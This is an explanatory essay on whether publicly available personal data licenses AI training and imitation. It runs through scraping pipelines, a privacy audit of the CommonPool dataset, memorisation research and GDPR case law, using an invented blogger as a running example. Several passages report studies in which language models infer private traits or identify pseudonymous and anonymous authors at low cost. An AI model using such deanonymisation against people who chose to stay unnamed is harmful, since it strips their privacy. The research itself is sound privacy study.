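# Whether public availability of personal data should license AI training and imitation

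## What does it mean for public data to license training or imitation?

Generative AI systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, learn to produce text, images and sound from very large collections of existing material, much of it from the open web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages for anyone to use, gathered 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. Developers use such archives for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers so that it predicts the data better. Many of the pages contain personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. People write about themselves and others online, and governments publish registers of names and addresses.

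Whether companies may use this material is disputed in both law and ethics. Companies usually defend the practice by saying that the material is publicly available, meaning that anyone can reach it without special permission. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), five of six leading developers acknowledge in their privacy policies that they obtain public internet data for training, and two of them, OpenAI and Meta, add that it may include personal information. Companies could also use this defence for individualized imitation, which is output that resembles the voice, style or persona of one identifiable person, by arguing that the person's columns or recordings were public.

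### The licence argument

The licence argument is that anyone may use public information for training or imitation because it is public. "Licence" here means permission, with or without a signed agreement.

The idea that public availability licenses the use of personal data is older than generative AI. Hartzog (2019), in *The Public Information Fallacy*, found it throughout the privacy debates of the preceding two decades. Google defended its Street View photographs by saying that any passer-by could see the same things, and police in Tampa defended scanning the faces of a Super Bowl crowd by saying that nobody can expect privacy in a public setting. Solove and Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape*, call public availability the most common defence of scraping, the automated copying of information from web pages. Clearview AI, which scraped more than three billion images to build a face-recognition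 tool, relied on this defence, as did OpenAI. hiQ Labs, which scraped LinkedIn profiles, also relied on it, arguing that users had no privacy interest left in those profiles.

People who rely on the argument seldom write it out. In steps, it would go like this:

1. The information is publicly available.
2. Anyone may read publicly available information.
3. Whoever may read information may copy it and keep the copy.
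4. Whoever may keep a copy may train a model on it.
5. Whoever may train a model on a person's material may use a model to imitate that person.

Therefore public availability permits both training and imitation.

The argument that public availability licenses training and imitation involves four permissions: to read a page, to copy and keep it, to train on it, and to imitate the person in it. These are separate, though the word "public" makes them look like one. People often grant one and refuse the next, as when a theatre lets its audience watch a play but not film it.

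There are good reasons to accept the early steps. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who rejects the argument, fairly stated its appeal in a passage that Hartzog quotes: nobody can reasonably insist that others avert their eyes, and if people may look, it is hard to stop them remembering and telling. Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* starts from citizens whom police arrested under wiretapping laws after they filmed officers' misconduct and put the videos online. A right to privacy in public would have helped the officers. On training in particular, *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that a model that learned only from licensed news archives and journals would cope badly with dialect, informal language and niche subjects.

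These reasons don't support the later items on the list, though. Anderson's concern for accountability supports filming a police officer and publishing the film, but it doesn't support a company synthesising the officer's voice.

### Mira, and how her information became public

Mira is an invented person who writes a public cookery blog and hosts a podcast. She has published 300 blog posts, 40 podcast episodes and one post about an illness she had, all on the web. A friend published a photograph of her on the friend's own site. Her entry in a business register is also online, because a law required it.

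Some statutes treat all of these routes to becoming public alike. Reynolds's *The 'paradox' of publicly available data* quotes Oregon's privacy act, which excludes information from its definition of personal data if it is lawfully available through government records or widely distributed media, or if a company reasonably understood that the consumer had lawfully made it public. Other laws define the exclusion differently. But the route matters a great deal for the licence argument, because the usual justification for premise 2 is that the person gave something up.

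Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of that justification as the standard one. Suppose you own a picture and have a right that others not look at it. You waive the right if you invite or allow people to look. On Thomson's view, you also waive it, without meaning to, if you leave the picture where others would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it. After that, nobody wrongs you by looking. Rumbold and Wilson point out that the same reasoning would seem to apply to anything a viewer can infer from the picture.

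In 2014, Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. It did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue", but permanently took the app down nine days after launch amid protests. The protests show only that people minded, and Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether Radar violated anyone's rights. They make the narrower claim that a person can waive privacy by publishing, but cannot do so unintentionally. Anything she published by accident stays protected, and so does anything she did not know others could infer and would not have wanted public. On this view, if Mira had never written about her illness but a series of low-salt recipes had revealed it, she would not have waived privacy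 about her health. The post she did write is a harder case because she published it on purpose.

The waiver account does not apply to the photograph. Mira's friend may have been free to post it, but the friend cannot waive Mira's rights for her. Podcasts raise the same problem with Mira in the friend's position. When a guest tells a story about his brother, Mira publishes information about someone who has not published it himself.

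The register needs a different justification. Mira had no choice about the entry, so the case for making it public rests on the legislature's authority and on some purpose, such as letting customers find out whom they are dealing with. This justifies reading the entry, but whether it justifies any other use depends on the purpose, which can stop applying. Reynolds gives the example of criminal convictions that a court has since expunged, which data brokers still circulate because they copied the record while it was open.

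Even premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Solove and Hartzog observe that "public" can describe how widely something is known, it can be an official designation, as with a register, or it can simply mean "not private". Using the word in this last sense assumes the conclusion. People also do not always make a clear decision to publish their own data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large scraped dataset, points out that platforms change their privacy settings and that users often do not realise their content is publicly indexed.

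### How a page becomes training data

Premises 3 and 4 concern what a company does with a page after finding it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, divides scraping into four steps in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Training comes after these four steps.

The developer first chooses sources, which commonly include news sites, forums, social media, public registers and personal blogs. Most of Mira's items are therefore typical targets for scrapers. A developer can set narrow criteria or let a crawler follow every link it finds. The EDPB warns that a company taking the second approach may have little idea what personal data it is collecting. A properly designed crawler also checks robots.txt at this stage, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone,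 but nothing in the technology enforces those instructions.

The next step is extraction, in which the crawler copies the page to the developer's storage. If Mira later edits or deletes her post, the copy stays as it was. Premise 3 is weakest at this step, because a human reader forgets most of what she reads and cannot search the rest like an archive.

Software then cleans the pages, stripping out code and duplicates. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a recent language model, keeps a page's core text and discards menus and boilerplate, so it could easily discard a footer in which Mira asked people not to reuse her writing. Developers also filter for personal data, but the filters work best on data with a fixed format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and less well on something like a paragraph about a diagnosis. In the pipeline that *K2-V2* (2025) describes,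 removing personal information eliminated almost no documents, presumably because the software takes out the identifiers and leaves the rest of the page.

The developer then removes low-quality pages and stores the rest in a uniform format. The main training mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), a model whose makers publish their data, contained 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Mira's 300 posts would be a tiny share of that.

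Training begins after the developer has copied and stored the page. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, over an enormous quantity of text so that more likely words score higher. OpenAI says that the finished model keeps no copies of the text, and compares it to a teacher who has studied a subject and can explain it without reciting the books. The comparison is too generous, because models do reproduce some of their training material, which researchers call memorisation. It also leaves out the dataset. Whatever the weights retain, a defence of training as a kind of reading does not cover the copy made beforehand.

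Mira probably could not find out whether any of this has happened to her. OpenAI says it may train on public blogs, and its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which state law requires, mentions text, images, audio and audiovisual content. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names specific datasets in its California disclosure.

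### How a model comes to imitate someone

A model can pick up a person's style during general training as a by-product of learning to predict text. This works best for people who appear often in the data. A request for a paragraph in the style of a famous novelist will produce something recognisable, but a model asked to write like Mira may produce the prose of a generic food blogger.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set, such as one author's works. The EDPB notes that developers use scraped data for this as well. Three hundred posts that had almost no effect among trillions of tokens can make up the whole fine-tuning set, and the model then shifts towards Mira's turns of phrase.

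The remaining method involves no training on Mira's work. A user pastes a few of her posts into a prompt and asks for another one like them, or gives a voice generator a clip from her podcast. The model's weights do not change, and keeping her work out of every training set would not prevent this.

So premise 5 is wrong about how training and imitation are related. A system can imitate a person without being trained on her data, and most training on a person's pages never leads to an imitation of her. A policy can consistently allow training and forbid imitation. ITIF, which firmly defends training on public data, wants regulators to leave training inputs alone and act against harmful outputs. Its main example of a harmful output is the exposure of sensitive personal information, not imitation, but such a policy could still include a rule against copying Mira's voice.

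### Privacy, copyright and persona

Disputes about public data also tend to confuse privacy, copyright and a person's interest in her persona. Privacy concerns what others learn about a person and where that information goes. Copyright protects the wording, recording or picture, not the facts in it, and belongs to whoever made the work or acquired the rights. A person's interest in her persona concerns who may use her name, face, voice or manner.

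Copyright, privacy and control over one's likeness are separate issues, so resolving one may not resolve the others. A company that rewrites Mira's post about her illness may copy no protected sentence and still tell strangers that she was ill. Her friend can license the photograph to a developer but has no power to license Mira's face. A company could also produce a new episode of her podcast, using a synthetic version of her voice and a script she never saw, without repeating a line she wrote or revealing any fact about her.

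| Item | Privacy | Copyright | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 blog posts | Slight for recipes, more for family stories | Mira's | Her writing style |
| 40 podcast episodes | Hers, and that of people her guests discuss | Mira's, perhaps shared with guests | Her voice |
| Post about her illness | Strong | Mira's | Slight |
| Friend's photograph | Mira's | The friend's | Her face |
| Business register entry | Her name and business details | Not hers | Slight |

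The table lists interests, not how far any legal system protects them. Still, a developer who has dealt with one column has not dealt with the others. In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a developer leaves out works whose owners have objected to data mining and, as a separate precaution, limits memorisation and makes it easier for people to exercise their data rights.

Solove and Hartzog found that most US scraping suits are disputes between companies over property and contract, in which the people whom the data describes are seldom represented. A judge could decide who may scrape the site that hosts Mira's podcast without considering how the scraping affects Mira.

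Opinion research has a similar limitation. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be able to train on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour; among practitioners, 64% were against and 31% in favour. Respondents came from university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures are weak evidence about any national population, though recruitment alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The wording of the question is a bigger limitation. It asked about the consent of copyright holders, so a respondent who wanted to protect Mira's recipes and one who wanted to protect her medical history would have given the same answer.

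## Whose personal data is in public training sets, and what do models retain of it?

Unlike most training sets, DataComp CommonPool is open to outside inspection. Researchers assembled its 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models and released them in April 2023. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, by Rachel Hong and colleagues, reports an audit of the dataset.

CommonPool's curators took its links and captions from Common Crawl's snapshots of the web between 2014 and 2022. They distribute the links rather than the images, so each user runs a script to download the images from the web. People have downloaded the DataComp datasets more than two million times. It is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on CommonPool, but the dataset overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an older collection used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

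### The audit of CommonPool

In April 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly sampled 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million links. They used software to read any text in the pictures and a detection tool to flag likely names, card numbers and similar items. The tool made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so they checked the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

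They found credit card numbers with the security code and holder's name, as well as passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. They did not give a total for these. Another 142 items contained someone's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation.

They did estimate a total for résumés. A keyword search found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Removing fakes, illegible scans and pictures of other things left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés that matched a LinkedIn profile or a news story on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. The sample is a thousandth of the full collection, which should therefore hold about 168,000 such images, or between 136,000 and 200,000 allowing for sampling error.

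CommonPool's download script blurs every face that a detection program has marked, unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues used a similar method to estimate how many images contain faces that the program missed. They ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images, and it found faces in 1,445 where the original program had found none. They checked these by eye, and 854 showed real people; the rest were drawings or errors. Scaled up to all 12.8 billion images, that is between 100 and 119 million.

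These ranges account only for sampling error. The text searches were in English, résumés did not count if their owners had no public profile, and faces did not count if both detectors missed them, so the true totals are probably higher. But the totals are of images, not people, and some résumés appear more than once. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels (20 by 20), and it would be hard to recognise anyone from that alone. However, 52 of the 854 images had a name in the picture or caption, which by the same arithmetic suggests roughly seven million such images in the full collection.

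CommonPool holds pictures and captions, so it is a poor guide to the long documents that language models train on. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, an open text collection from 2020, contains 12.6 million email addresses. Newer collections do better at removing addresses. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports that in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web collection, 3.74% of sampled documents contain a placeholder where an address used to be, and only 0.009% still contain an address. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained on FineWeb2, acknowledges that names and phone numbers may remain.

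### Who put it online

Who uploaded the material matters to the licence argument. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person an image is about from the person who uploaded it, and their examples suggest that these are often different people. One picture shows an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Some résumés list referees' contact details, the name of the applicant's father or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

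Even when people upload their own documents, a dataset may contain a copy taken from another site. Of the 168 confirmed résumés, 134 came from the servers of Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and Bing and Pinterest largely serve pictures that first appeared on other sites. Hong and colleagues traced one military document showing a social security number to a social media account in the name of the person it concerned. CommonPool had taken the document from a different site, so deleting the original would not have removed that copy.

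They did not measure how often the uploader and the subject differ, and it is hard to see how they could have. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a record of only 70 of the 168 résumés. The claim that the two often differ therefore rests on individual cases and the kinds of site involved. A developer who scrapes billions of images without looking at them knows even less about who posted each one.

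People also publish personal information without noticing. Many cameras save a photograph's location in the image file. In a check of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% gave exact coordinates. If Mira posts photographs of her dishes taken in her kitchen, she may also be publishing her home address.

### How much a model can repeat

A model may not retain all the personal data in its training set. To test for memorisation, researchers usually give a model the words that come just before a passage in its training data and check whether it continues with the passage itself. Subramani and colleagues did this with 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile, using Pythia, a family of open research models trained on that dataset. The largest model they tested repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, including almost 20% of the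 email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest repeated 2.7%.

Some of this may be guesswork, since a model given Anna Kowalska's name and her employer's website can produce anna.kowalska@ and the rest without ever having seen the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages by measuring how much of each target the prompt already contained. Their largest model reproduced about 1% of email addresses, and in those cases the prompt already contained, on average, about 90% of the address. When they counted only addresses with less than half in the prompt, the rate fell almost to zero. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can sometimes reproduce text it never trained on just as readily, so a test needs unseen text for comparison.

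Subramani and colleagues made no such comparison, so an unknown part of their 13.6% is not memorisation. Guessing from names is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same model repeated 14% of the IP addresses, which nobody can guess from a name, though a log file may list a nearly identical address one line earlier. Luo and colleagues also tested different models, so their near-zero result does not simply replace the higher one.

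Hardly anyone types the opening of a training document into a chatbot. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared that method with more ordinary prompts on three open models, and searched the full training data for the outputs. The models produced an output of 50 or more tokens that matched the training data in full at most 3 times in 10,000 when given everyday sentences, and 14 to 52 times in 10,000 when given the openings of training documents. With no prompt at all, they often reproduced as much as they did from those openings, but most of that was software licences, code and templates.

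Licences and templates recur all over the web, and repetition is a known cause of memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and stresses that memorisation is very uneven. Famous books are an extreme case. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got two commercial models from 2025 to reproduce 70% and 77% of the first Harry Potter novel simply by asking, though most of their experiments with eleven books recovered 10% of the text or less.

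A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce one of Mira's blog posts word for word if only one or two copies of it exist. It is more likely to reproduce her email address if the address appears at the bottom of all 300 posts, unless the developer's cleaning software removed it.

### What a model can work out about a writer

A model can also reveal things that no page states. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that large models could infer traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 system reached 85 to 92%. These figures probably overstate how accurate models would be on ordinary posts. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that such tests tend to use clean text containing personal clues, while most posts are noisier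 and may have little to do with the trait being inferred. A model that worked out Mira's illness from her low-salt recipes would be making this kind of inference.

Lermen and colleagues went further and tried to identify people by name. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and gave up on nearly all the others. The cost was one to four dollars per person.

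Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify than those of people who link to their LinkedIn page, who are not hiding. They also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. They judged that it identified 9 of 33, but had no answer key to check against. People who have written more are much easier to identify. When the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two profiles and tried to match them, they succeeded for 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

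That agent could search the web. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a model could identify the author of a single text without search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year.

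Without search, the model could use only the text and what its weights retained from training. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing had probably been in its training data. A related model, Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it described as very familiar, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. Some of this accuracy may come from clues to a writer's expertise, which a review also reveals, rather than from style. Either way, the model retains information about these people that a test for repeated passages would miss.

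### Is memorisation the wrong worry?

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the wrong risk. It lists five kinds of privacy incident: a model repeats its training data, a provider exposes users' chats, an agent leaks documents it has access to, a model infers traits from harmless-looking text, or a model gathers scattered public facts about someone. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions. The paper also surveys 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, of which 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats, and under 8% with agents, inference or the gathering of facts.

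Their survey shows what researchers have studied, but it is not evidence of where people are harmed. Their view needs support from experiments, and later experiments on public data mostly provide it. An ordinary blogger has little reason to fear that a model will reproduce her posts word for word, but more reason to fear that it will connect them. However, the percentages are not directly comparable. The high identification rates come from people who write a lot or were not hiding their identities, and none of the studies measured actual harm.

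The distinction between memorisation and inference is also less clear than the title suggests. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built searches the live web, so leaving Mira's blog out of every training set would not protect her from it. The recognition ability that Desai and colleagues measured does depend on training, so leaving her blog out would probably prevent that recognition. But deleting the blog now would not remove it from existing models.

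### Did people choose to make this data public?

Some people in the dataset chose to make their information public. Job seekers want strangers to read their résumés, and about 113,000 of the 12.8 million items in the CommonPool sample mention celebrities. But the child in the hospital bed did not choose this, and neither did the referees whose phone numbers appear on someone else's résumé. People can also change their minds. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sampled links no longer worked, in some cases because the site now refused access, but the captions were still in the dataset. The dataset does not record which items their subjects chose to publish, so a company cannot prove that everyone made that choice by showing that every page was public when it collected the data.

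Inferring personal information from text is a problem even when people chose to publish the text. Someone who posts on Reddit under a pseudonym has clearly chosen to withhold their name. The conference reviewers had not published their reviews at all.

A defender of the licence argument could reply that these people did publish other work under their own names, and that a well-read colleague might have recognised them too. This reply has some merit, since Lermen and colleagues say their agent uses the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly makes the job cheaper. That shows recognition was always possible, but not that anyone agreed to it. People who relied on the effort it took to identify them were not being careless.

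Suppose Mira once asked for advice about her debts on a forum, under a made-up name. She also chose to publish 300 posts about cooking under her own name. A model trained on enough of the cooking posts could use them to connect her name to the post about her debts.

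## Does the GDPR allow training on personal data because it is public?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy statute since 2018. It covers the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, copying, storing and almost anything else a computer can do with it. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller, and it needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, which include consent but not public availability.

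The GDPR does not forbid training on public personal data. Developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, a ground that allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a lawful aim and the person's interests do not outweigh that aim. Developers have a stronger case under this ground if the data was public, and most of the European dispute is about how much stronger.

### The Finnish tax lists

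The leading case on published data is the European Court of Justice's *Veropörssi* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Satamedia* after one of the companies involved. Finnish law makes taxpayers' incomes public. A company collected the figures from the tax authorities and printed the names and incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper. Satamedia, which had the same owners, then sold the data by text message. A customer sent a name and a town and received that person's income for about two euros.

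Nobody disputed that the tax data was public, and the Finnish court was concerned about what the companies did with it afterwards. Finland's data protection law exempted files that contained only unaltered material from the media, and the Finnish court asked whether such files fell outside EU law altogether. The Court of Justice held that they did not. It reasoned that a general exemption for published information would largely deprive the law of its effect, because a state could remove people's protection by publishing their data.

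The judgment interpreted a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced. But the GDPR defines personal data and processing in much the same way, and it contains no exemption for published data. Such an exemption would make no sense alongside Article 14, which requires a controller that obtains data from somewhere other than the person concerned to disclose the source and whether it was publicly accessible.

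The companies still had a possible defence, because EU law lets member states exempt journalism. The Court interpreted journalism broadly enough to include a paid text-message service, provided its only purpose was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. Finland's courts later decided that publishing the tax data wholesale was not journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the companies' freedom of expression. An AI developer would struggle to use this defence for training, since copying a page into a training set discloses nothing to the public.

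### The legitimate interest test

Under Article 6(1)(f), the controller must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB applies these conditions to scraping in its draft Guidelines 03/2026, which were open for public comment until 30 October 2026. Guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who write them also enforce the GDPR, so the draft is a good indication of how they would treat a scraper.

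A developer that trains on data scraped by another organisation, such as Common Crawl, cannot pass these duties on to that organisation. Each is in principle responsible for its own processing.

The first condition, that the interest be lawful, clearly stated and real, is easy to meet. The EDPB has accepted that developing a conversational assistant can qualify. If the purpose of a general-purpose model is still undecided, the draft recommends that the developer describe the objective in broad terms, for example by saying whether the project is commercial or scientific.

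The necessity test is harder to meet, because a developer must show that the processing serves its purpose and that no equally effective, less intrusive method exists. The draft suggests narrower collection, synthetic data, or pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names and other identifiers. It also accepts that training may require very large volumes of data.

A language model needs a great deal of text, but it hardly ever needs any particular person's text. Almost everyone's pages are individually unnecessary, yet a developer that left them all out would have no model. The draft does not address this puzzle directly. The EDPB in effect avoids it by looking at categories of data. A developer can usually do without bank transactions, location data and sites used mainly by children, and should exclude them before collection starts.

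Most disputes are about the third condition, the balancing test, which weighs the developer's interest against the interests of the people whose data is used. The EDPB cites people's interest in controlling their data and the risk that they will censor themselves if they know that scrapers collect everything. It also cites deepfakes and the risk that a model connected to web search might identify people who meant to write anonymously. These concerns carry more weight when the data is more private or the collection more indiscriminate. It also matters that developers cannot easily remove a person's data from a finished model.

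If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. The draft's suggestions include:

- leaving out pages that could expose someone to abuse or physical harm
- leaving out anything behind a login
- limiting collection to a certain period
- publishing an updated list of scraped sites
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins
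- removing duplicates, so that the model memorises less

These safeguards are supposed to go beyond what the GDPR already requires, but the draft lists the exclusion of intrusive sources as both a duty and a safeguard. A developer could not tell from the draft whether excluding a patients' forum counts as an extra safeguard or merely complies with the law.

Two of the draft's worked examples show where the EDPB thinks the limits are. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no extra measures against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a text model will generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. The draft has no example of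 a developer between these two, who scrapes broadly, filters out some of the personal data and describes its sources in general terms. Many developers probably fall into this group.

### What people could have expected

Public availability helps a developer most in the balancing test, where processing is easier to justify if people could reasonably have expected it. The EDPB says that, as a rule of thumb, people who make their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect that others will process it. It treats an article on an open blog as more public than a restricted post on a social network.

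Whether people expect their data to be scraped depends, according to the EDPB, on the purpose, the kind of data, the type of site, whether the person is a child or a public figure, and what the site tells its users. The EDPB considers that people can expect developers to train on material they upload to a platform that permits scraping and warns users about it, but not on material they upload to one that blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training.

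Letting notices shape expectations creates a problem. If every platform warned its users about scraping, everyone would expect it, and the balance would shift towards developers although nobody had gained any choice. The EDPB partly guards against this by saying that a controller does not create a reasonable expectation merely by giving people the information the law requires, but its own example of the platform that warns its users is slightly at odds with that. The theory of contextual integrity, covered in a later section, offers a way to judge expectations without relying on notices.

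### Purpose, notice and the right to object

Besides having a legal ground, a controller must follow the purpose limitation principle in Article 5, which requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. A company that collected posts to run a social network therefore has to consider whether training on them is compatible with that purpose. Article 6(4) lists the factors it should consider, including the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the consequences for people and any safeguards.

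A developer that scrapes data collects it for its own purpose, so it may find this principle easier to satisfy at first. The principle matters more if the developer later changes that purpose. If it gathered Mira's blog to teach a model general English, it could not assume that this purpose also covered selling an imitation of her.

Under Article 14, a controller that obtained personal data indirectly must normally inform the people concerned within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says controllers should not use this exception routinely unless they are working on archives, research or statistics, but its examples suggest that large scrapers will often qualify. In one, a developer collects two decades of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers, and need not contact the thousands or millions of people who may have written them.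 In another, a developer that fine-tunes a model on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, using their names and email addresses, must inform each of them.

People may therefore be more likely to receive a notice when a company singles them out than when it scrapes the whole web. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Mira's blog alone could hardly claim that notifying her would take disproportionate effort if her email address appears under every post.

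A developer that uses the exception must still publish a notice that identifies its sources as fully as possible. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses, with dates of collection. Such a list would be much more detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's California disclosures.

Article 21 gives people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interest. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the controller must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override theirs. The EDPB suggests that developers go further and let people opt out before collection begins, without giving reasons. A later section discusses whether an objection has any effect after training.

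The GDPR may also apply to the finished model. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said that a model is not automatically anonymous just because training has turned text into numbers. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of obtaining that data from it, deliberately or by accident. The memorisation experiments in the previous section are therefore legally relevant, although a developer can argue that a low memorisation rate under artificial prompts meets the standard.

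### Health, beliefs and other sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which includes data on health, sexuality, beliefs and ethnicity, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Anyone who scrapes such data needs both an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6.

The exception that looks most useful covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". It gives publication a direct legal effect, but only if the person published the data themselves. The Court of Justice has interpreted this exception narrowly.

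In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court considered data that Facebook had gathered about its users' activity on other websites and apps, some of which could reveal sensitive facts such as sexual orientation. It held that visiting a site does not manifestly make anything public. Clicking a "like" or "share" button manifestly makes information public only if the user has deliberately chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it available to an unlimited number of people. This makes it doubtful that the exception covers a post that is public only because of the platform's default setting.

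*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024) concerned Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion that was open to the public and streamed online. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made that fact public, and left the Austrian courts to decide whether he had. But it held that even if he had, his statement did not permit Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered from outside websites and apps, for personalised advertising.

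This comes close to rejecting the licence argument outright. Schrems had stated the fact publicly, but the Court still did not treat his statement as permission to use other data that pointed to it. In a 2022 case from Lithuania (C-184/20), the Court had also held that data can be special category data even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation.

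A strict reading of these cases would create serious legal problems for anyone who scrapes the web. In *Bundeskartellamt* the Court also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Every large web scrape contains sensitive items, many of them about people who never published anything.

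Developers hope to avoid this result through an earlier case, *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019). Four people had asked Google to stop linking to pages that contained sensitive information about them. If Article 9 had applied to search engines in full, Google would have needed an exception for each sensitive page before linking to it. The Court held that Article 9's prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to check a link when the person concerned asked.

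The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant to training, but it sets four conditions. The activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The developer must have collected the sensitive data only incidentally and unintentionally. It must be difficult or impossible to tell how much sensitive data there is, and so to keep it out. Finally, the developer must do what it can to prevent the data from spreading, by filtering before collection, deleting sensitive items as soon as it identifies them, testing whether outsiders can extract them from the model, and monitoring the model's output.

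The argument's weak point is the comparison with a search engine. Google can remove one link without changing anything else, while a developer has no comparable way to remove one person's diagnosis from a model. On the other hand, searching for a person's name shows anyone the sensitive page, while a model may never reproduce a diagnosis that appeared once in its training data. The EDPB does not decide which difference matters more. It leaves developers to show, case by case, that the reasoning applies to them, and this will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules on training.

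### Meta's win in Cologne

One appeal court has considered these arguments in a case about a company's training plan. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It paused after the Irish regulator intervened, then set a new start date of 27 May 2025. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025 (15 UKl 2/25).

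It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI. On necessity, it found that training requires large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and that Meta had no equally effective alternative. In the balancing test, it relied heavily on Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find and leave out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Meta had also notified users, who could object or make their posts private.

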